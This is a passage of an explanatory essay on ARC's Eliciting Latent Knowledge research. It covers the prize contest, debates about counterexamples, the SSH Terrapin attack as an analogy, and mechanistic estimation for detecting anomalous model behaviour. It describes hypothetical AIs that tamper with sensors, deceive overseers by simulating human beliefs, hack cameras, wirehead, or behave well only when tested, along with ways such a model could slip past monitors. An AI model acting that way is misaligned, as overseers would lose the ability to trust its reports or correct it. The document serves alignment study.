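The breaker's reply is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent false story always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. Finding that story might be slow if the reporter had to run the whole predictor repeatedly to learn where people go wrong, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human net has N variables and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N could reveal many human errors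 using negligible compute. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large speed advantage.

They also had three ideas without clear counterexamples:

- **Combine the penalties with imitative generalisation.** People would learn the tricks that a high-scoring reporter uses, then keep the translation and discard the rest.
- **Specify only part of the reporter.** The builder might say that a diamond is some rare, hard and sparkly arrangement of quarks, and let a computer find the arrangement that fits what people know about diamonds.
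- **Ask why a reporter is consistent.** A translator is consistent because it exposes structure that the predictor already has, while a simulator is consistent because it searches for a consistent story.

The third idea excited them most, although they admitted they couldn't say precisely what a "reason" was. These ideas were so loosely specified that the breaker had little to attack, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for them.

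### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any scheme that survived all the counterexamples so far. It offered up to $50,000 for a scheme it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. It also gave a total of $11,000 to four people who had already made proposals. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to early proposals like these, many of which rely on extra sensors or experiments.

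One proposal was to keep some sensors out of the predictor's training and show their readings only to the people writing labels. The reporter could still learn to predict all the sensors and simulate a person who sees the full set. Another proposal was to train a model to predict what any imaginable sensor would show, but the model would have data only from real sensors. If it could distinguish imaginary sensors from real ones, it might treat an imaginary sensor as something odd that somebody had typed into the dataset.

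An AI could also suggest experiments to expose tampering afterwards. But an experiment can itself tamper with a sound vault and produce alarming evidence. The builder might hope that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But if an AI that tampers for 10N + 100 timesteps can undo its work in N, then 200 timesteps of tampering take 10 to reveal, and 3,100 take 300. Tampering from scratch would take less than 300, so the vault with the most tampering looks the safest.

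Another proposal was to look for plans that resemble visible tampering, because a small change to a covert plan should make the tampering visible. The breaker imagines an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan then cuts the power, and no tampering occurs. ARC claimed only that these failures were possible.

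The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest in February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prize-winning schemes had generally survived the listed counterexamples. ARC then described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. Several ideas were new to ARC, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected.

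### What the contestants proposed

Many contestants started from the fact that the translator's answers can differ between situations that look identical on camera, while the simulator's don't. A builder could therefore reward answers that vary between such situations. But the simulator can earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Proposals based on this idea earned honorable mentions.

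The group of proposals with the most prizewinners rewarded the reporter for *useful* answers, usually by having a second AI use them to guess the predictor's activations, the values inside its network. A dishonest reporter could hide information about the activations in its choice of words. Contestants blocked this by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC then supposed that the reporter could hide the information in details that people had no way to check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions rules out the moon example, but wherever tampering is possible, the video leaves other things undetermined, including whether anyone tampered. ARC awarded prizes because it considered its supposition a substantial extra assumption.

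Other contestants tried to detect the human model inside the simulator, for example by testing whether another AI could easily use the reporter to predict people's behavior. A simulator with scrambled code would pass this test if unscrambling the code were harder than learning to predict people from scratch, because the code would then not help the other AI.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden jumps in the reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of robberies, a fake screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until by the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The translator's answers about the ninth and tenth robberies are nearly the same, while the simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". But it is hard to define a small change in the world. If the predictor represents the world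 in sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but changes the meaning a lot, so the translator's answers jump too.

Several schemes limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it can again stop once it has read enough to predict what people will believe. Giving it a fixed set of activations avoids this, but fails if the predictor lists facts in the order it computes them, because information about the diamond then has no fixed position. Random subsets don't help if simulating people's beliefs requires fewer activations than translation does, because nearly every subset that allows translation then also allows simulation.

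Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous contestant, proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could answer questions but no longer reveal the video. The most efficient compression might compute what people would believe and store only that, including their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that any computer could do this efficiently enough. The simplest version would have to list every possible world.

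Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's state just enough to alter one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the later computation, and asking people whether the other answers still made sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by checking one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it found any, it would treat the change as a coded "what if" question and answer as a person would.

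Another family of schemes started with a predictor so simple that translation was the easiest way to answer, then enlarged it in small steps and updated the reporter each time. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. These schemes fail if the predictor learns a completely different way of predicting. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the reporter needs a new translator for it, and adding a simulator may be easier.

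Another scheme had the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons in human terms. The predictor could get useful help by describing the situation honestly, but it could also get it by describing a fictional one, such as a room with a computer in the corner running whatever calculation the predictor needed.

Some simpler proposals had more direct replies:

| Proposal | What breaks it |
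|---|---|
| Train on increasingly careful human judges and extrapolate to the truth | The reporter may simulate a somewhat better judge who still misses some tampering |
| Train in simulations where the developers know the truth | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty may not transfer to the real world |
| Hide parts of the input at random | A simulator can allow for the missing parts and still be cheaper than translation |
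| Reward answers that help people predict the video | The simulator's answers help more, because they describe a world that works as people expect |
| Keep the reporters that agree with one another | This helps only if training has already produced some translators |

### A common obstacle with different details

*Prizes for ELK proposals* traces all of ARC's counterexamples up to that point to an ontology mismatch, since translation would be easy if the predictor used human concepts. But most of the schemes fail only if something else about the world is also true. The complexity penalty fails only if the predictor is very large, the time penalty only if the simulator's inference is easy, and the penalty on working with many predictors only if the predictor also has a short description.

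The contest announcement lists nine such features. Contestants had to handle a world with all nine or argue that some were impossible or incompatible. If one world could have them all, the builder would face a single hard case instead of a new one each time. But the nine features weren't enough to defeat every scheme, and ARC needed further assumptions to break the prizewinning ones.

The record also covers only part of ELK, since nearly all of it concerns predictors that do ordinary inference with unfamiliar concepts. A more complicated predictor might train smaller models, each with knowledge that the main reporter can't access. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

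ARC first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the translator over the simulator. By the end of 2021, several of its techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the case, and ARC no longer found it clear "whether there is any fundamental difficulty at all". There might only be many technical difficulties with particular approaches. If there was a fundamental difficulty, ARC thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. It hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The proposals ARC described after the contest include neither an unbroken scheme nor a counterexample that cleanly captures a fundamental difficulty.

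## How much does a counterexample on paper prove?

The breaker has won almost every round of the search for an ELK solution. How much we can learn from this about whether a solution exists depends on how often the breaker is wrong. A breaker who can find fault with any scheme will reject the good ones too, so the list of rejected schemes will be just as long whether or not a solution exists. The breaker can also make the opposite mistake and pass a flawed scheme because nobody thought of the case that breaks it.

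Cryptographers can settle many disputes over whether an attack works by running code. Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, gives the example of an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that takes a few hours against a weakened version. Anyone can run it and check that it recovers the keys. Nobody can run a failure story about an AI that doesn't exist yet, so the builder and breaker have to judge whether it could happen.

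### When a story counts as plausible

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. A commenter on *My research methodology* asked where he draws the line. A loose standard lets the breaker use anything logically and physically possible, while a strict one reduces the game to asking what will probably happen. Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He expects the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible as the schemes improve, and he aims to reach the point where it is obviously absurd.

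This standard can rule stories out because a story has to hold up as details are added, and each detail is another chance to notice a contradiction. One of his stories is about an AI that hacks the cameras to get better ratings from people. He suggests testing it by specifying how the AI fools them and why the hack improves the ratings. The AI might write configuration files with security holes that nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps the AI's job is to design a computing cluster, and the attacker corrupts the tests of the cluster's speed.

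Nobody can write out a plan that people can't understand, which limits how concrete this story can get. One reader got around the problem by making both the overseers and the AI less intelligent, so that a person can follow the plan even though the overseers can't. In this version, some very dim goblins build an AI as smart as a person and reward it for assembling Ikea furniture. The goblins lose track of anything hidden behind a screen. The AI turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and gets credit for producing it by magic.

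Christiano concedes that the models in his stories are unrealistically simple, since no real network would work purely by deduction from a list of axioms. But he expects powerful models to do some things that resemble deduction or simple physics, and he doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking will work on complicated thinking. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part. This is a good answer if a scheme needs every part of the model to behave well. It is less convincing for a monitor that needs only one telltale part, because such a monitor might work better on a messy model.

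### A story that fits every scheme

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked the method but wasn't sure he could use it. His basic worry about AI is that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought training produces or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that he could raise this against any scheme:

1. Developers train a model M to do a task X with an algorithm A.
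2. When they designed A, they failed to consider some circumstance C.
3. M learned a rule H that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens, and M fails.

Shah couldn't say what C and H would be for a scheme whose supervisors have strong AI assistance, since those supervisors could presumably think of anything he could. But he thought the story met Christiano's bar, because there is probably some way to fill in the details that fits everything we know. If a story like that is enough, the breaker can reject any proposal without reading it, and a rejection is not evidence against the proposal.

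Christiano replied that this is basically where he starts. The most trivial story is that the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened, and in his research he tries to find out whether that is plausible for a particular scheme. He wants to know what about H and C causes the model to kill people. He usually begins by describing a model that behaves well in training and might be deadly elsewhere. He then tries to defeat his own story, for example by showing that some other model does even better in training or is easier to find by training. If the story survives, he adds more detail, and he backtracks if the details contradict each other.

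By this test, the human simulator is a much better counterexample than Shah's generic story, because the breaker can say exactly what rule the model learned, when that rule fails and why training might produce it.

The test has no natural end, though. Specifying a model completely would mean filling in perhaps a billion parameters. Christiano instead probes whatever details he likes a limited number of times, then accepts that the story is plausible enough. Shah didn't think they disagreed about this, but said he couldn't yet reproduce the intuitions Christiano uses to decide when to stop.

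Mark Xu (2022), in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, also says that rejecting an algorithm because of a plausible story about how it fails takes "a lot of judgment". Xu, who wrote the ELK report with Christiano and Cotra, advises researchers to distrust the feeling that an algorithm is "intuitively broken" and to keep working until they can state exactly why it breaks. This should prevent some wrongful rejections, but two careful breakers could still disagree about the same scheme.

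### The model that simulated atoms

Christiano's story about an AI that simulates atoms shows what adding detail can do. The scheme under attack was imitative generalisation, the search for a better human picture of the world. In simplified form, the search maximises

log P(picture) + log P(videos | picture),

where the first term measures how probable people find the picture and the second how well it predicts.

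Suppose the best picture consists entirely of facts about atoms, and there is an easy way to read the video data off the simulated atoms of the developers' own computer. People can then predict the videos from the atomic facts without knowing which atoms make up a diamond. If they give a particular translation from atoms to diamonds a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, adding it lowers the first term by about 10 bits and leaves the second unchanged. The search therefore leaves the translation out, and people get a picture that predicts the videos perfectly but doesn't show them whether the diamond is there.

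This version proved impossible because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. It would have been a mistake to reject the scheme because this version failed.

The argument requires only a way to predict the videos without referring to diamonds, not a complete simulation. Even an AI that takes shortcuts could use concepts that are more fine-grained than ours, or just alien, and specifying how they relate to our concepts would still take extra bits without improving any predictions. Christiano thought about this version and concluded that it could probably happen.

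One reader doubted that even this leads to egregious misalignment. People would surely notice that their new picture couldn't answer questions about anything they cared about, and would tell the computer to search again before using the picture to choose plans. This objection is fair if the story is meant to show deception. The scheme would still fail, but because throwing away the best predictor would make it uncompetitive, rather than because of a hidden danger.

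A simplified case can also mislead by leaving out what a solution would use. Xu considers two cameras that each show a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked the camera. If a single hack always affects both, then

x = d OR h
y = d OR h,

where x and y are what the cameras show, d is the diamond and h is the hack. Swapping d and h changes nothing, so no reporter could work out from these equations which of them is the diamond. It would be easy to conclude that the problem is impossible. Xu asks instead what structure the model is missing. In another version of the example, he adds obstacles that can hide a real diamond from a camera but can't hide a hacked image. With those, d and h no longer play the same role. He recommends going back to the real problem whenever a simplified one looks impossible, since computers often solve real instances of NP-hard problems very quickly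 by using structure that the worst case lacks.

### Ruling out too much

Researchers can reject a scheme that would have worked because of a coherent story about how it might fail. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski warns against reading the breaker's claims as predictions. His example is wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its own reward signal instead of doing its task. A newcomer might gather from the literature that researchers are confident AIs trained on rewards will do this. Demski says the point is only that rewards can't rule it out. If a plan relied on AIs wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

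The alignment researcher Alex Turner, commenting on Demski's post as TurnTrout, complained that the method makes researchers assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

Suppose developers train a network to imitate people and then reward it for approaching diamonds. The breaker says the network might learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't be modelling its own training in any detail at that stage, so the first rewards would attach to its concept of a diamond, leaving little for later training to attach to the reward process. He accepted that this could be wrong, but thought researchers should find out which training settings make it true, for example by locating the concepts behind the network's early decisions and watching how the rewards change them. In his experience, people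 tended instead to conclude that basic reinforcement learning was ruled out.

Demski answered that the builder can make Turner's argument, and that if the dispute depends on something testable, the builder can test it as the next move. He thinks of the game as cooperative, with both players wanting a robust plan and each mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. He also thinks that if the alternatives go badly, the players should return to plans that had looked unpromising. He suspected that Turner had found a bias in how people play rather than a flaw in the game. Turner partly agreed, saying he had been criticising the process as he remembered people practising it.

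Turner's complaint is harder to dismiss under ARC's rules than this exchange suggests. Demski also allows a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder can answer that a counterexample is too unlikely to matter. If a plan fails only when a set of fair coins all land tails, the risk might be unacceptable with 10 coins (1 in 1,024) but is negligible with billions. The breaker can reply that one unlikely failure suggests many similar ones, whose combined probability may be too high. In ARC's worst-case version, the builder can't defend a plan by arguing that a failure is unlikely, so the breaker would win the round even if Turner's experiments showed that networks almost never learn to pursue the reward.

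Demski and Turner continued to disagree about how much experiments can show. Demski doubted that results from current networks would carry over to much more capable ones, because a large enough network might already contain both the wanted and the unwanted pattern, and training would then have to select between them. Turner replied that one could say this about any loss function, even a perfect one, which is close to Shah's worry about stories that fit every scheme. Demski concluded only that training will probably have to use information from inside the network as well as its outputs. On this reading, his counterexample rules out a large class of methods but not all of them.

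Demski also values the game for clarifying concepts. If words like "optimization" and "values" keep coming up whenever the builder tries to fill in a plan, researchers probably need better definitions of them. He takes a fiddly technical objection as a good sign, since a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have explained why instead. A counterexample can help clarify concepts even if it later turns out to be wrong.

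### How a flawed scheme can pass

No ELK scheme has got far enough for wrongly accepting it to be the main worry, but one might. Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography illustrates this danger. Cryptographers have exact definitions and proofs, which alignment researchers mostly lack, and attackers have still broken systems with security proofs. Wei Dai asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident that an alignment scheme's definitions, assumptions and proofs were right.

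Christiano thought that theorists could usually foresee such attacks, and that the breaks happened mostly because people didn't care enough about security to act on the warnings. He suggested SSH as a test case, the protocol that administrators use to control computers remotely. He guessed that if you compared a theoretical model of SSH with a modern implementation, somebody would already know of an important weakness that the proof missed. If not, he thought an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort.

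There was already a precedent from 2009, when Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed how to recover 32 bits of an encrypted SSH message with a probability of about 1 in 260,000, far better than guessing. They also explained why the existing security proofs didn't cover their attack. Researchers extended the theoretical model to include the feature the attack exploited. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, then gave security proofs for newer ways of encrypting SSH traffic.

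The next break came two years after Christiano's suggestion. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, showed that someone who controls the network between two computers can delete messages from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either side noticing. SSH tries to prevent this by having each computer count the packets it sends and receives. The code that authenticates an encrypted packet also covers the packet's number, so a missing packet should make the next check fail. But the counting begins during the unencrypted handshake and doesn't restart when encryption begins. The attacker can therefore slip in a handshake message that the client ignores but still counts:

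| What happens | Packets sent, by the server's count | Packets received, by the client's count |
|---|---|---|
| The handshake is under way | 2 | 2 |
| The attacker sends the client an extra message | 2 | 3 |
| The server sends its last handshake message | 3 | 4 |
| The server sends its first encrypted packet, and the attacker deletes it | 4 | 4 |

The server numbers its next packet 4, as the client expects, so the check succeeds. An attacker could use this, for example, to turn off a feature meant to stop eavesdroppers from working out what someone is typing from the timing of their keystrokes. Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers on the internet supported an encryption mode that was vulnerable to the attack.

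The 2016 proofs assumed that both counts start at zero when encryption begins. This is false for SSH, but the error was hard to spot because the paper left out the pseudocode that would have shown the assumption. The problem was that the model did not match the protocol. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes the same point about software in general: a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world.

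This supports half of Christiano's guess. The proofs did leave out an important attack that is easy to describe once found, but it was hard to find. In 2015, a researcher emailed the group designing TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most websites, about a similar attack on their draft. The designers changed the draft so that the counts restart, and nobody is known to have truncated the finished protocol this way. That is what Christiano would want a counterexample on paper to achieve. Yet another eight years passed before anyone published the corresponding attack on SSH, which was already running on millions of servers.

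SSH may be an unusually hard test. In his slides on the attack, OpenSSH developer Damien Miller describes SSH as 1990s cryptography, and he knows of no security proofs for it from before it became a standard. An alignment scheme that faced a breaker from the start might do better. Christiano also questioned the comparison, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary. If a scheme succeeds at that, no hostile AI will be looking for the cases it missed.

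### Failing to find a counterexample

When nobody can break a scheme, researchers have grounds to believe only that it works in the plausible worlds they have considered. A solution has to work in all plausible worlds, including those nobody has thought of. The cases missing from the SSH proofs included every connection in which an attacker had shifted the counts.

The same gap reappeared after the Terrapin attack. Some of SSH's encryption modes had resisted it, but it was unclear whether that made them secure. Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, built a model in which the attacker can set the counts, and tested each mode against attackers with different powers over the messages:

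| Encryption mode | Attacker sees only encrypted messages | Attacker also knows their contents | Attacker chooses their contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| CTR, Encrypt-and-MAC | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| CBC, Encrypt-and-MAC | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |

Terrapin had broken only the first of these four. Two of the other three were vulnerable to stronger attackers, one through an attack that Schwenk and colleagues discovered while studying the model. Only AES-GCM was secure in every column, and that result also depends on the new model describing SSH accurately.

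A failed search for flaws is better evidence when the searchers would probably have found any that existed. SSH had published proofs and years of expert attention, and the experts still missed this flaw. A new alignment scheme would have a much shorter record and vaguer definitions, so Christiano's hope of some years without a plausible failure story looks like a minimum. Before using a scheme where failure would be catastrophic, he would also want people to prove what they can, attack the system with hostile inputs, and test whether it still behaves well when the training procedure is made as bad as the safety argument allows. Such experiments can expose cases that nobody had imagined.

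### What a rejection establishes

One sound counterexample is enough to reject a scheme, so a rejection can be much more secure than a pass. But a rejection supports a much narrower conclusion than "this can't work".

The complexity penalty, for example, fails if the predictor is so large that the direct translator is longer than the human simulator. This counterexample rules out any scheme that relies only on the reporter's length to separate the two. It doesn't show that real predictors will be that large or that their concepts will be that hard to translate, and it doesn't rule out schemes that select the reporter in some other way.

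## What did ARC propose after no ELK scheme survived?

Every ELK scheme tried to train a reporter that would be the direct translator. After the prize contest, ARC turned instead to explaining why a model behaves as it does, in enough detail to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. The ELK report had already suggested asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, but it didn't precisely define what counts as a reason.

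### The same picture for a different reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's idea for using such reasons without translating the model's concepts. In the SmartVault's easy training cases, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in the room and light from it reaches the camera. If an algorithm could find the part of the predictor's computation that accounts for those forecasts, it could check whether the same part accounts for the diamond on the screen under a new plan. If a robber leaves a convincing fake, the picture is the same but a different mechanism produces it, so people can reject the plan.

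This approach avoids the ontology mismatch behind ARC's counterexamples to the ELK schemes. Nobody has to work out how the predictor represents diamonds. The algorithm only has to detect that the picture was produced in an unfamiliar way, even if no person could describe either the usual mechanism or the new one. But it addresses a narrower question. A new lamp in the vault might also trigger an alarm by changing how the picture is produced, so an alarm wouldn't show whether the diamond was gone.

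The algorithm also needs a definition of an explanation. Proof is too high a standard, since mathematicians have good reasons to believe many regularities they can't prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for something weaker, a general framework for reasoning deductively to a best guess. They started from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

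Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how this works. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, both would be prime about once in (ln N)² numbers, which predicts roughly 6,200 pairs below a million. But any prime n above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 brings the estimate part of the way back down. After all such corrections, the prediction is about 8,250 pairs, and the true number is 8,169.

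An explanation in this sense is a set of connections that a simpler estimate leaves out. It is not a proof, and a further argument may overturn it. But the idea gave ARC a possible account of what a reason is, which it had been missing, and a way to judge explanations, since a good one should lead to an accurate estimate.

### Dividing by 2³⁰ instead of m

A mechanistic estimate of a model's behaviour is worked out from the model's internals, without assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones. Michael Winer of ARC illustrates the idea with a problem about whole numbers. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) after checking only m of them.

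Someone who samples adds up the m checked values and divides by m. This treats the checked numbers as representative of the rest.

Winer's mechanistic estimate is instead based on two assumptions. The first is that the value is +1 about half the time, so the initial guess for the average is 0. The second is that the values at different numbers are unrelated, so checking a number gives information only about that number's contribution. The unchecked numbers keep their guess of 0, and the estimate is the sum of the m checked values divided by 2³⁰.

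Suppose m is 1,000 and the checked values add up to −40. The table compares the two estimates, and does the same for a function that always returns 1:

| Function | Sum of 1,000 checked values | Sampling | Mechanistic, with no further explanation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liouville | −40 | −0.04 | −0.00000004 | Very close to 0 |
| Always 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0000009 | 1 |

For the Liouville function, the mechanistic estimate is better because it isn't affected by noise in the sample. Its assumptions could have been wrong, though. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0, but that alone doesn't show the values at different numbers are unrelated.

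Sampling immediately gets the answer for a function that always returns 1, while the mechanistic estimate is hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) accepts this result for a similar example. A thousand 1s in a row show that there must be a reason, but not what it is, and a mechanistic estimator is allowed to answer 1 only once it has the reason. ARC believes there is a short explanation to give the estimator whenever a function behaves this regularly.

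This refusal to extrapolate makes sense when the function is an AI that may behave well only when watched. If such a model passes 1,000 tests, someone estimating by sampling would conclude that its failure rate is probably well below 1%. But the model may have recognised the tests, which would make them unrepresentative. Under the mechanistic rule, the 1,000 passes show only how the model behaves on those 1,000 inputs, and the estimate for all the others has to come from what the weights do.

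Winer applies the same rule to the model's parts. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, an estimator can't assume that they always do. Otherwise a model could pass inspection if its components behaved well only on the inspected inputs. The estimator can still use randomness, for example to choose which cases to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat the unexamined ones as similar.

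Knowing a model's structure can also help estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so someone who only ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see it happen. The Alignment Research Center estimates that someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

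### The matching sampling principle

By 2025, ARC wanted a standard for telling when a mechanistic estimator is good enough, and it chose random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about a computation M, such as a neural network architecture, with parameters θ. The computation takes two inputs, a context c and an input x, and the goal is to estimate its average output over random x for a given c. The conjecture goes as follows:

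For every M there is an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M) / ε²).
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]], where M runs with parameters θ.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match the computation and accuracy of sampling the model 1/ε² times. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can use about as much computation as 10,000 runs of the model, and its average squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the output's variance.

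ARC added the context c to close a loophole in its first version, where the explanation could simply state the average. With a random context, the same explanation has to support answers to a huge number of questions, and it has no room to list every answer.

This is still a worst-case claim, because one estimator has to work for every possible setting of the parameters, including settings that an adversary chose. But the explanation may vary from model to model. An ELK builder had to choose one scheme before knowing what training would produce, whereas this estimator relies heavily on an explanation fitted to the finished model. The explanation can be as long and as unreadable as the model, because only the estimator has to use it.

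ARC still hopes for a compact solution, now in the form of an estimator. An estimator that worked for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, would yield an estimator for every architecture.

Developers need to be able to find the explanation, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. E tracks the training run and builds the explanation as the model is trained. The error bound then holds on average over the random choices made in training. If explaining took as much compute as training, developers would need twice as much in total, which ARC calls a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The ELK report set a stricter limit, allowing a scheme only slightly more compute than ordinary training.

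ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a program reads 100 bits, but its output depends only on the first 10 and is effectively random across their 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation can identify which bits matter, but the estimator must then check combinations one by one. With time for 512 checks, it does slightly better than a sampler. ARC expects trained networks to have far more structure, and expects an estimator that always at least matches sampling to do much better than sampling on them.

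### Following a distribution through a network

The clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed function to each neuron. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a particular network with random weights and estimate its average output without running it on any input. They use cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022.

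Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, all the higher ones are 0, so they measure how far a distribution departs from that shape. The algorithm carries them through the network one layer at a time:

1. Choose the highest order K to keep track of. The inputs are independent Gaussians, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
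2. At a matrix multiplication, update the cumulants exactly. If the means are μ and the covariance matrix is Σ, multiplying by weights W gives Wμ and WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order k needs k copies of W.
3. At the function on each neuron, update them approximately. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The algorithm writes it as a series of polynomials suited to a Gaussian and drops the higher terms.
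4. Repeat until the output, then report the mean.

With the random weights in the paper, a neuron in the first layer receives a roughly Gaussian signal with mean 0 and variance 2. After ReLU, the signal's mean is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56, and its variance is about 0.68. The next matrix combines these means using the network's actual weights, so the final estimate is specific to this network.

The simple version doesn't work well enough. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping terms that depend on them does little harm, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. With these corrections, the error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

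They proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough ε, the best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The best version is therefore faster by a factor of n once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but they ran their experiments with ReLU, on networks up to 256 neurons wide. They measured the error by comparing each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples.

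With two hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000, and with four layers by 10 to 100. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor operations take up most of the running time, but the researchers expect better engineering to fix this.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. In one test, Wu and colleagues changed the last step to output the probability that a neuron exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling at that budget is worse on average than guessing zero, because it almost always turns up no cases, and when it does turn one up, the estimate is far too high.

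They also trained a small network using only these estimates, with no training examples. It learned to imitate another small random network, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates get worse as training makes the weights less random.

ARC has matched sampling on some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers the volume where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap, the number of solutions to random logic puzzles, and the permanents of random matrices. These problems have no learned parameters, so they need no explanation and leave the most ambitious part of the conjecture untested. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which he expects to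 be much harder, would be to update the estimator as training changes the network.

ARC made its first serious attempt at learned weights using a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC plans to record the important quantities during training and pass them to the estimator as its explanation. In November 2025, ARC reported that it could do this part but was still looking for an efficient way to add up the resulting infinite series.

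### A contest over deeper networks

In June 2026, ARC opened the problem to outsiders through a contest. Contestants got the weights of random networks and a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and had to estimate the networks' average outputs as accurately as possible by any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, ranked entries by their squared error multiplied by the share of the budget they used, with no extra credit for using less than half.

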